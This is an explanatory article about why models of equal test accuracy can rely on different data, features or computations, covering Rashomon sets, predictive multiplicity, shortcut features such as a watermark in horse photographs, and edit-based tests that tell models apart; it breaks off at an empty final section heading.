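# Same prediction, different reasoning: why equal accuracy does not show how a model reaches its answers

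## What does it mean for two models to reach the same prediction by different reasoning?

Two models can get the same score on a test, or even give the same answer to every question in it, while depending on different training examples, different features of the input or different internal computations. The score does not show this difference, which may appear only when someone uses the models on inputs unlike those in the test. Decades ago, psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked how much a system's behaviour reveals about how it works.

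### Two classifiers for fish and dogs

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use a simple example in which the classifier labels each photograph "fish" or "dog". They took the photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and used 900 of each kind for training.

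To build such a program, a programmer writes a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of rules about fins and fur. The program combines the parameters with the pixels of a photograph to compute how probable each label is. A deep neural network, which stacks many layers of simple arithmetic, has millions of parameters or more.

Training is the process that sets them. It needs a measure of error, the loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a photograph of a fish, a classifier that puts 90% on "fish" has a loss of about 0.1. At 50% the loss is 0.7, and at 10% it is 2.3. Write $z_i$ for a training photograph together with its correct label, $\theta$ for all the parameters and $L(z_i, \theta)$ for the loss on that photograph. Training then looks for values of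 $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $n$ is 1,800. The training program finds such values using the gradient, a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times, usually using a small batch of photographs at each step.

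Training is partly random. The program draws starting values for the parameters at random and shuffles the photographs before dividing them into batches. With a common technique called dropout, it also switches off a random part of the network at each step. A number called the random seed determines these random choices, so changing it changes the run and, normally, the final parameters. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied the starting values, the batch order and the dropout one at a time, with 100 networks for each setting. Varying any one of them was enough to produce distinct models of comparable accuracy. Researchers call the collection of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one a Rashomon set.

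To test whether a classifier works on photographs outside its training set, the developer holds back some labelled examples. These held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data. Accuracy is the share of them that the classifier labels correctly. Koh and Liang's neural network, a version of a design called Inception, labelled 591 of 600 correctly, or 98.5%. That figure does not show which photographs the network got wrong, and a fish correctly labelled with 51% probability adds as much to it as one labelled with 99%.

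### What "reasoning" refers to

Two classifiers reason differently when their predictions depend on different things. Using the word "reason" this way does not imply that either classifier thinks. We can look for what a prediction depends on in three places.

One thing a prediction can depend on is the training data. If a classifier labels a photograph "fish", we can remove one of its 1,800 training photographs, retrain with the same seed, and check whether the probability of "fish" changes. If it does, the prediction depended to some degree on the missing example. Koh and Liang start from this counterfactual, but they estimate the effect because measuring it for every training photograph would take 1,800 more training runs.

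Two models that make the same prediction can also rely on different input features. An input feature is any property of the photograph that the prediction may depend on, such as the animal's outline, the texture of its skin or the colour behind it. If repainting the background changes the classifier's answer, the background mattered. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label well in the photographs at hand but isn't what the task's designer had in mind. For example, blue water is a good sign of a fish in most collections of photographs, but a classifier that relies on it may miss a fish on a fishmonger's slab.

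Finally, there is the computation, the operations that turn the pixels into the label. An investigator can study it by altering a component inside the model and recording the effect on the outputs.

Two models can differ in one of these places without differing in the others. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of their network and reused lower layers from earlier training. The visual features those lower layers compute were therefore learned from the earlier data, not from the 1,800 photographs of the fish-and-dog task. A network trained from scratch on the 1,800 photographs might depend on the same fins and outlines, even though it learned to detect them from different data.

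Many language models write out steps before they answer. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes this text as at best a partial and unreliable record of the process that produced the answer. For this comparison, the written steps count as output, just as the answer does, so two models could write identical steps and still compute their answers differently.

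### Three kinds of sameness

People who say that two models "do the same thing" may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence to confirm or rule out.

The loosest sense of "same prediction" is equal accuracy. Suppose two fish-and-dog classifiers, A and B, each get 591 of the 600 held-out photographs right. If their nine mistakes are the same, A and B agree on every photograph in the test. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 18 photographs, or 3% of the test. In general, two models of equal accuracy can disagree on up to twice their error rate, so at 90% accuracy they could disagree on a fifth of all inputs. Researchers call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity, and anyone who has both sets of answers can find it by comparing them.

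*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a clinical example in which equally good models place the same patient at low, medium or high risk, so the recommendation could be monitoring, hospital admission or intensive care. If two models give different answers to the same input, they must compute those answers differently, but agreement does not show that they compute them the same way.

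Two models match more closely if they agree on every ordinary input. Suppose A depends on the shape of the animal and B on the colour of the background. As long as the fish in the photographs are in water and the dogs are on grass or carpet, A and B give every photograph the same label. Apicella and colleagues use the term decision-basis multiplicity for cases where models of comparable accuracy give an input the same label based on different features. Koh and Liang reported something similar for their neural network and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Both could be correct about a photograph but "get there in very different ways".

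If a dog is cut out of its photograph and pasted onto open water, A labels the image "dog" and B labels it "fish". The two classifiers are therefore different functions (in the mathematical sense, a complete assignment of outputs to inputs), even though they gave the same labels on the photographs that were available. Real classifiers rarely rely on a single feature. Two of them may well use both shape and background in different proportions, and a single edit might then shift their probabilities without changing either label.

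Rather than editing inputs to look for the difference, Apicella and colleagues compared attribution maps across pairs of models that had given the same answer. These maps score each part of an input by its contribution to the prediction. The researchers write that a mismatch between two maps is evidence about which features are associated with a prediction, not a causal claim about the models' internal computation.

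In the strictest sense, two models make the same predictions when they give the same answer for every possible input. Nobody can check this for photographs by trying them all, because even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots has about $10^{236}$ possible versions. Addition on a clock face has few enough inputs to check. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 2 plus 4 is 1, because the count returns to 0 after 4. There are only 25 pairs of numbers to add. A program can produce all 25 answers by looking them up in a table or by applying one rule to each pair.

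*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses this example and also gives both programs the same confidence. At the setting the paper uses for trained networks, each program assigns a probability of about 83% to the correct answer and about 4% to each of the other four. The two programs therefore produce identical outputs for all 25 possible questions.

The two programs still respond differently to a change made inside them. Changing the table's stored entry for 2 plus 4 leaves the other 24 answers as they were, while changing the rule shifts all 25 together. Lžičař measures this difference by counting the independent ways a small internal change can move the outputs. Each pair has five probabilities that must add up to one, so four of them are free to vary. The table can vary them separately for each of the 25 pairs, which makes 100 independent changes. The rule uses one set of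 five probabilities for every pair, arranged by how far a proposed answer is from the true sum, so it allows only 4. For a clock with $p$ hours, the counts are $p^2(p-1)$ for the table and $p-1$ for the rule, or 1,210 and 10 at eleven hours.

Lžičař also measured the counts in trained networks that answered every question correctly. An ordinary network on the five-hour clock gave 100, and a network with the sharing built into its design gave 4. Untrained networks with random parameters gave the same counts, so the counts reflect which changes the design permits, not what the network learned in training. The count of 100 therefore does not show that the ordinary network had memorised a table. That count also drops to 4 if the investigator considers only changes of the shared kind. To find a model's mechanism by looking inside it, an investigator first has to propose one and say which internal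 changes would leave it intact.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a partial table for the five-hour clock that holds only three answers. The table has no coherent answer for 2 plus 4, a pair outside its training data, whereas the rule gives 1. The partial table and the rule are like the background classifier and the shape classifier, because they agree on familiar inputs but a well-chosen new input distinguishes them. Only a complete table requires looking inside the model to distinguish it from the rule.

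### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did, because a program can give the same answers as a person but reach them differently. Computers, for example, do arithmetic in binary, using different steps from the ones people learn at school, and get the same results. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to the person it models if it accounts only for the observed inputs and outputs. A strongly equivalent theory also gives the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure, that produces those outputs.

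Strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense also requires a shared functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations from which the algorithm is built. Pylyshyn's 1980 article *Computation and cognition* distinguishes this architecture, the mind's fixed capacities, from the algorithms and representations a person uses on a particular occasion. Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of how a problem-solver works.

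Weak equivalence is also ambiguous. If it covers only observed behaviour, the shape classifier and the background classifier are weakly equivalent until someone tests them on an edited photograph. Richardson and colleagues define it as computing the same function, which is true of the complete table and the rule but not of the two classifiers. Much of the confusion about models that "behave identically" comes from switching between these two meanings.

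The vision scientist David Marr explained how different systems can perform the same computation in different ways. His example in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer can perform it with a serial algorithm, and a laser with photographic plates can perform it optically in parallel. Marr (1982) later set out three levels at which one has to understand such a device: what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and its physical machinery. The choice at one level only loosely constrains the choice at the next. For example, a cash register and a child who adds from right to left, carrying digits, may use the same algorithm despite having no physical parts in common.

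Pylyshyn describes a mysterious box that gives off electrical spikes. A double spike usually comes just before a single one, except after a certain run of long and short blips, when the order reverses. A program that reproduces this pattern would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English text in Morse code. A single spike is the letter e, a double spike is i, the special run is c, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German instead, the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is the same. Similarly, the link between fish and blue water is a property of the photographs, and a classifier's success on more photographs of the same kind does not show whether the classifier depends on that link.

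Psychologists found ways to tell weakly equivalent procedures apart without examining the brain. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg that Pylyshyn recounts, people memorised a few letters and then pressed a button to show whether a test letter was among them. Each extra letter in the memorised set added the same amount of time, whether or not the test letter was in the set. A search that stopped at the first match would have covered only about half the set on average when the letter was present, so the result suggests that people searched the whole set every time. Both kinds of search give the same answers and differ only in their timing. Timing doesn't help with a standard image classifier, because it does the same amount of arithmetic for every photograph. But an investigator with access to the model can read and change every number in it, which Sternberg could not do with his subjects.

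Marr pointed to failures as another kind of evidence, because different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. Marr and Tomaso Poggio concluded from human performance on visual tasks that the brain does not use their first algorithm for seeing depth with two eyes. The same approach can expose a classifier that depends on the water, but it cannot distinguish the complete table from the rule, because they give the same answer to every input.

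## Why can a held-out test not tell two processes apart, and what kind of test can?

The more accurate two classifiers are on a held-out test, the less often they can disagree on it, so high accuracy makes the test a poor way to tell them apart. A test that separates them needs inputs on which they disagree, and somebody usually has to make them.

### How often two accurate classifiers can disagree

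Two classifiers with the same accuracy $a$ can disagree on at most $2(1-a)$ of inputs, or twice their error rate, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. At 95% accuracy, the limit is 10%.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a slightly more general version. If the second classifier's error rate may be higher than the first's by up to $\varepsilon$, the limit becomes $2(1-a)+\varepsilon$. The paper also gives an example that reaches the limit, with 100 data points and two yes-or-no features. Each combination of features has 25 points, and a point is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right. There are four ways to do that, each wrong on a different combination. All four have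 75% accuracy, any two of them disagree on 50 points, and every point gets a wrong label from one of them.

At 99.9% accuracy, the limit on disagreement falls to 0.2%, or two images in a test of 1,000. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that models with high test accuracy must mostly agree on images from the same source as the training images, whatever features they use. They imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by traces of the camera. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so this classifier would do well on held-out photographs without depending on the animal. The limit of $2(1-a)$ applies only to inputs from the same source as the training images. On photographs from elsewhere, the camera classifier and one that depends on the animal could disagree every time.

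### A shape rule and a background rule

Suppose the fish-and-dog classifiers A and B are strict rules, where A depends only on the animal's shape and B only on the background, and the correct label always follows the shape. If every photograph shows a fish in water or a dog on land, both rules score 100% on a test of any size.

Now suppose the animal and the background mismatch in 2% of the photographs. A test of 200 then contains four mismatched photographs on average. A and B both classify the other 196 correctly, so A gets 100%, B gets about 98%, and the whole difference comes from those four. The chance that a test of 200 contains no mismatched photographs is $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%. For a test of 50, it is 36%.

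A score of 98% is also hard to interpret when nobody knows the rule in advance. A classifier that depends on shape but makes random mistakes on 2% of photographs gets the same score as B. But B gets every mismatched photograph wrong, while the error-prone shape classifier gets about 98% of them right. An auditor who suspects the background can therefore score the classifier on the mismatched photographs alone. Collecting 100 of them from this source would take about 5,000 photographs, but the auditor can make 100 with as many edits by pasting dogs onto water. This works even if the source never produces a mismatch, provided the pasting leaves no traces that affect the classifier.

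When the training data and the held-out test leave several different models equally acceptable, researchers speak of underspecification.

### The observational floor

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove that a cleverer analysis of the same photographs cannot do better. They call this theorem the observational floor.

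The theorem concerns a learner, meaning any method that takes a set of observations and returns a guess about the process behind them. Write $V$ for the set of candidate processes that fit all the observations without error, $P^{*}$ for the true process and $\hat P$ for the learner's guess. An edit changes one or more features of an observed input, and each edit has a cost, for example one unit per changed feature. For two processes $P$ and $P'$, let $R_r(P,P')$ be the share of the permitted edits costing at most $r$ on which the two give different answers. Then

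$$\sup_{P^{*}\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\,R_r(\hat P,P^{*})\ \ \ge\ \ \tfrac12\,\max_{P,P'\in V}R_r(P,P')$$

The left side is the learner's error rate on edits for whichever process in $V$ makes that rate highest. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over any random choices the learner makes. The right side is half the disagreement between the two candidates in $V$ that disagree most.

To prove this, let $P$ and $P'$ be two candidates that both fit the data. The learner has the same data whichever is true, so it makes the same guess. On every edit where $P$ and $P'$ differ, that guess can match at most one of them. Its error rates against $P$ and $P'$ therefore add up to at least $R_r(P,P')$, so one of the two is at least half of that.

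Suppose a photograph shows a fish in water, and the permitted edits are to replace the background with grass or the fish with a dog, but not both. The shape rule gives "fish" after the first edit and "dog" after the second. The background rule gives the opposite answers. The two rules disagree on both edits, so the floor is one half, and in the worst case no method does better than tossing a coin.

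More photographs from the same source help only if they show new combinations of features, because the right side depends on which combinations have occurred and not on how often. After the first photograph of a fish in water, further ones rule out no more candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish combinations that the source produces but that have not yet appeared from combinations it never produces. If 2% of photographs are mismatches, a large enough sample will contain both fish on land and dogs in water, and the floor drops to zero. If the source never produces mismatches, the floor stays the same at any sample size.

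The theorem covers the worst case, so a learner can still be right. A training procedure that happens to favour shapes would give the correct answer here, but the reason for trusting it would have to come from outside the photographs. Similarly, McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that anyone who chooses the simplest explanation that fits is relying on simplicity as an assumption and should declare it.

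McCormick also proves that if two mechanisms generate identical data but give different answers to some question, then at every sample size any method has at least a 50% chance of answering wrongly under one of them. Gregor Mendel's work on peas illustrates this. When hybrid plants are crossed with each other, their offspring are round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in the proportions 9:3:3:1. A false rule could produce the same proportions by using two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, whatever the parents are. Each coin would only need a three-quarters chance of giving the more common trait, round or yellow. Counting more offspring of the same cross cannot show that this rule is false. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant can, because Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the false rule still predicts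 9:3:3:1.

McCormick trained small neural networks only on the hybrid cross, then tested them on the new cross. On average, they gave round yellow offspring a probability of nearly one half, while Mendel's rule gives one quarter. Networks also trained on labelled examples of the new cross came within about one percentage point of the correct probability for each kind of offspring.

### The coloured digits

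Khanzadeh and colleagues tested their theorem on images that they could edit precisely. Each image contains three handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, in ink that ranges from green (a hue of 0) to red (a hue of 1). Digits of 5 or more count as large. One digit is a pointer, which selects the left one of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small. For example, if the pointer is a 7 and the digit on the right is a 9, the label is 1.

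In the ordinary images, large digits have hues between 0.75 and 1 and small digits have hues between 0 and 0.25. A rule that ignores shape and counts any hue from 0.5 up as "large" therefore labels every such image correctly. The researchers trained plain convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, on up to 60,000 of these images. They then changed one digit at a time, either recolouring it to a hue on an eleven-step scale or swapping it for a digit of the other size, and compared the networks' answers with the shape rule's labels.

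They also trained networks on data in which a few digits had a random hue. Each cell in the table below shows the error on held-out images, followed by the share of single-digit edits on which the network disagreed with the shape rule.

| Training images | Hue always follows size | One digit in 100 has a random hue | One digit in 10 has a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0% / 26.4% | 0.3% / 26.3% | 3.9% / 25.5% |
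| 3,000 | 0.0% / 26.3% | 0.0% / 25.5% | 1.1% / 16.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.0% / 26.5% | 0.1% / 13.3% | 0.4% / 3.2% |

When hue always followed size, training on 200 times as much data did not change the networks' results on the edits. The shape rule and the hue rule disagree on 26.6% of the edits, so these networks had in effect learned the hue rule. The figure is no higher because many edits change neither rule's answer, such as edits to a digit that the pointer does not select. When one digit in ten had a random hue, more data helped because it contained more mismatched digits.

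The networks' ranking is also reversed in the bottom row. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the hue rule, but the networks with a perfect held-out score were wrong on more than a quarter of the edits, while those with the most held-out errors were wrong on 3%.

In a simpler version with pure red and pure green ink, the floor for single edits is 25%. The networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 50% of these edits because the networks had learned to follow the colour rule completely.

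### Making inputs on which models disagree

If ordinary inputs leave two models in agreement, a tester can look for inputs that do not. Golan and colleagues built such images for nine digit classifiers, two classifiers at a time. To find an image $x$ that classifier A labels 7 and classifier B labels 3, their program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step so as to raise a score. In its simplest form the score is

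$$\min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\ p_B(3\mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7\mid x)$ is the probability that A gives to 7. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities means that the score is high only when both classifiers are confident and they disagree. Golan and colleagues call the results controversial stimuli.

Thirty people saw 720 of these images, along with 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how likely it was that each digit was present. Because each image was made so that two classifiers disagree about it, a person's answer counts against at least one of them. The classifier that best predicted the human ratings models what images of each digit look like, rather than only learning to map images to labels. Many of the images made for pairs of ordinary classifiers looked like nothing to people, which counts against both classifiers as models of human vision. Disagreement over visual noise may not matter,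 though, to someone who will only use a classifier on real digits.

Deliberately chosen inputs can reveal differences between models that randomly sampled inputs do not. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six neural networks by how well they predicted people's judgements of how different two faces look. No network did significantly better than all the others on randomly sampled pairs of faces, but when the pairs were chosen because the networks disagreed about them, a network trained to work out the settings of the graphics model that had produced a picture of a face did significantly better than the rest.

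### Interventional Separation Selection

Finding one disagreement does not show how many others remain. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure, Interventional Separation Selection, therefore tests a series of edits. It starts with every candidate process that fits the observations. At each step, it makes an edit for which the remaining candidates' predictions differ, by default the one that needs the fewest resources. It then records the network's output and discards the candidates that predicted a different one. It stops when no edit within a set resource limit separates any two remaining candidates.

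The version with red and green ink is small enough to follow by hand. By design, a separate sub-network reduces each digit to a single bit, and the rest of the network computes the output from the three bits. A bit might depend on the digit's shape, on its ink, or on both. Ordinary images contain only small green digits and large red ones, so they fix two of the four entries in each row below and leave the middle two open.

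| What the bit depends on | Small green | Small red | Large green | Large red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large and red together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three digits has four possibilities, so there are 64 candidates. Suppose the network depends on ink throughout, and the image has a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right. The pointer selects the 9, so the output is 1.

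Recolouring the 9 green gives an output of 0, which rules out "shape" and "either" for the right digit and leaves 32 candidates. Swapping the 9 for a red 3 gives 1, which rules out "large and red together" and leaves 16. Making the same two changes to the pointer shows whether it now selects the green 2, and cuts the 16 to 4. The left digit has no effect on the output until the pointer selects it, so an edit that tests it has to make two changes at once, recolouring the pointer and changing the left digit. Two such edits leave a single candidate, after six edits in total. No method can guarantee to finish in fewer, because each edit gives a yes-or-no answer and it takes six such answers to distinguish 64 possibilities.

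If the limit had been one change per edit, the procedure would have stopped after four edits with four candidates left. They differ over the left digit, but no single change to this image can reveal that difference. The procedure establishes only how the network responds to edits within the limit, which may not be enough to identify the process.

The procedure never discards the true process, because that process predicts every answer correctly. When the procedure stops, all the surviving candidates give the same answer to every permitted edit. Since the true process is one of them, they are all guaranteed to give its answers, even on permitted edits that nobody has made. An auditor can check the stopping condition without knowing which survivor is the true process.

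With continuous hues there are infinitely many candidates, so an optimisation program has to determine whether any edit still separates two of them. Here two candidates count as agreeing if their output probabilities differ by no more than 0.05, and recolouring a digit has a weight equal to the change in hue. At a limit of 0.5, certifying one image took an average of 13.6 edits out of roughly 212 permitted ones, with a total weight of 4.0. Trying permitted edits at random until the same stopping condition held took a total weight of 33.9. Running every permitted edit afterwards showed that no certificate failed for the 96% of images where the true process was among the candidates.

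Each certificate covers only one image, though, so the next image needs a new run. Swapping a digit counts as 1, so the limit of 0.5 allows only recolouring, and raising the limit to 1 takes the average to 37.6 edits. The researchers also designed these networks to have one internal number per digit that the candidates could describe. In an ordinary network, an auditor would first have to find where such information is.

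### When the true process is not among the candidates

The guarantee holds only if the true process is in the starting set. To see what happens when it isn't, Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks, each with two separate sub-networks for the pointer. One produces the internal number that every candidate treats as controlling the selection, but the other actually controls it. Both sub-networks depend on the pointer's hue and agree on every ordinary image, so the observations fit the candidates perfectly.

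In this test the auditor could also set the pointer's number inside the network directly. Changing the number's sign does nothing in these networks, but all the candidates predict that it switches the selection between left and right. The procedure only makes edits for which the candidates predict different results, so it never tests this one. At a limit of 1, 97% of the runs ended with a certificate that was wrong about some permitted edit, and nothing in the run gave any warning.

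The red-and-green version shows how the error spreads. To reach the left digit, the procedure flipped the pointer's bit instead of editing the pointer. The flip had no effect, so the output still came from the right digit. The procedure attributed that output to the left digit and certified the wrong row of the table for that digit.

The remedy is to make some edits at random, whether or not the candidates disagree about them. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of the false certificates. The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how often the certificate is wrong. If it is wrong on a share $\rho$ of the permitted edits, $k$ random checks all miss the error with probability $(1-\rho)^k$. If that share is 5%, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of catching the error.

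The false claim about the same three networks concerned what happens inside them. Their certificates were correct when the auditor could edit only the images, because one of the candidate processes, which selects by the pointer's hue, matches how these networks respond to every image.

The set of permitted edits therefore also limits which mechanisms a test can tell apart. *SIFT* (2026), which is about checking the reasoning that language models write out, proves that a detector limited to one family of interventions must give the same score to any two mechanisms that respond the same way to every intervention in that family. Neither more observations of the same kind nor a more powerful detector changes this. In the extreme case, two models agree on every possible input, and no edit to the input can tell them apart.

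### The same approach on text

For most models, nobody can list every candidate process, but we can list features a model might depend on and test them one at a time. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do this in *UNMASK* for classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A classifier could therefore use "never" as a shortcut, but this pattern in the data does not show that any particular classifier does.

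Their method has a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns associated with a label. They then check whether the classifier gives that label unusually often to sentence pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, much like the mismatched photographs. If it does, a language model rewrites the sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between them, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for that label falls.

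Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, after training both on MNLI. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa showed no dependence on the contradiction-linked patterns that affected BERT. The correlations in MNLI could not have revealed this difference, because they are the same for both models.

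The method cannot test a pattern that the language model never proposes, just as the procedure for the digits could not consider a process outside its starting set. The rewritten sentences can also cause errors. A program can confirm that the word "never" is gone, but the method relies on a second language model to judge whether the sentences still contradict each other. If they no longer do, the classifier should lower the probability of a contradiction, and the drop would not be evidence of a shortcut.

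## How much do equally accurate models differ in practice?

Models with nearly the same accuracy often give different answers to individual inputs, even when the same program trained them on the same data. In recent experiments on images, the share of test inputs on which at least two such models disagreed ranged from about 1% to 50%. It is harder to measure how often models use different features to reach the same answer, but there are clear cases of this.

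### Rashomon sets and ambiguity

Models that use different variables can often predict an outcome almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this problem after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants to predict an outcome from a weighted sum of five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, no two of which share more than one variable. Someone trying to learn which variables matter would draw a different conclusion from each equation.

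Breiman saw the same effect in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree (a model that sorts inputs by a series of simple questions) with almost the same test error. A small neural network, trained 100 times from different random starting values, reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) concludes from this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that statisticians who fit models to data cannot determine which model generated the data.

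To measure the effect, researchers have to decide which models count as equally good. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all models of one kind, such as every setting of the parameters in one network design, and let $L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ on held-out data. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{\,f\in\mathcal{F}\;:\;L(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}L(g)+\epsilon\,\}$$

Nobody can list every model in this set for a neural network. Researchers instead train a pool of models and keep those whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the pool. The loss is often the error rate, so if the best model has 87% accuracy and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, they keep every model with at least 86% accuracy. The pool contains only models that one training program produced, so it may leave out others that are just as accurate.

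The ambiguity of the set is the share of held-out inputs on which at least two of its members disagree:

$$\mathrm{Amb}(\mathcal{R}_\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)\ \text{for some } f,g\in\mathcal{R}_\epsilon\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of held-out inputs, and the bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Ambiguity can exceed twice the error rate, because that limit applies only to pairs of models. In the example from Marx and colleagues, any two of the four linear classifiers disagree on half the points, but the ambiguity of the whole set is 100%, because every point gets a wrong label from one classifier and the correct label from the other three. Adding a model to a set can raise the set's ambiguity but never lower it, so an ambiguity figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the set contains.

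### The watermark on the horse photographs

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) gave an early demonstration that models can perform equally well on a test while depending on different features. It compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular test for image classifiers made up of 9,963 photographs, each labeled with one or more of 20 kinds of object. Much of the same team extended the work in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

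The first model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It measures the pattern of light and dark in many small patches of a photograph and summarises how they differ from 256 typical kinds of patch. It does this separately for the whole image, three strips and four quarters, and a linear classifier then scores the combined summary. The second was a deep neural network, already trained on ImageNet, that the researchers trained further on PASCAL photographs.

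The researchers scored both models by average precision rather than accuracy. For each kind of object, a model ranks the test photographs by its score for that object. Average precision for horses is 100% if every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one, and it falls as photographs without horses move up the ranking. The Fisher vector classifier got 80.45% for horses and the network got 81.60%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Averaged over all 20 kinds of object, the figures were 59.99% and 72.12%. The network was the better classifier overall, but someone who only wanted to find horses would have had little reason to prefer it.

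To see which parts of a photograph each score depended on, the researchers used a feature attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for "horse" and works backwards through the layers. At each step, it divides the relevance of a unit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and got two thirds of its input from one unit and one third from another, the first receives 4 and the second 2. In symbols, the relevance of unit $i$ is

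$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. The sum over $j$ is there because one unit may feed several others. Under this basic rule, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the values that finally reach the pixels add up to the original score. Colouring each pixel by its value gives a heat map. The maps for the Fisher vector classifier are coarser, because the method has to spread the relevance of each patch evenly over the pixels in it.

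On a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's heat map was strongest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest on a small copyright watermark in the bottom left corner. The researchers found similar watermarks along the bottom of about 20% of the horse photographs. Users of the collection had overlooked them for years, and since the test photographs had them too, a classifier that depended on them would still score well.

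When the researchers removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the network's prediction barely changed. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

These edits were made to individual pictures, so they do not show how far the average precision would fall if every watermark were removed. The average heat map for horse photographs was also strong in that corner, so the classifier relied on the watermark in more than a few pictures. But about four fifths of the horse photographs have no watermark, so the watermark cannot explain the whole score. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps by similarity and found that on other photographs the classifier relied on the horse and rider, or on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery.

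The boat photographs are closer to the example of fish and water, because the Fisher vector classifier depended mainly on the water at the bottom of the picture. It predicted "aeroplane" for a photograph of a shipwreck on land, while the network's heat map still showed evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier summarises each area of the picture separately, so it can easily learn to rely on whatever regularly appears in one area. The network had also learned from the much larger and more varied ImageNet, whose labels include zebras and sorrel horses. The two models differed in both design and earlier training data, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

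The network had its own shortcut: it treated plain blue strips at the edges of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced these strips in aeroplane photographs. Filling the gaps differently had a strong effect on the network's output. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the heat maps by hand and found it only by sorting the maps into groups.

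### Models that differ only in the random seed

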